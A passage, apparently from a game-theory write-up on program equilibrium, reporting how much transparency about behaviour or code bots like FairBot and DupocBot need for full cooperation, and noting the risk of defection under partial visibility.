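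The threshold depends on the kind of information as well as on caution. With caution at 0.5, full cooperation required a transparency of 0.14 when the information was about behaviour and 0.07 when it was about code. These figures come from eight particular programs and one set of payoffs, so 0.48 is not a general measure of how much players must know about each other. They also depend on the assumption that the proofs DupocBot needs in its two unresolved matches don't fit in its budget. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

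With caution at 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, and full cooperation required both kinds of information to be complete. FairBot's protection from exploitation relies on the same certainty. A programmer who wants a program to cooperate with partly visible opponents has to accept some risk that one will defect.
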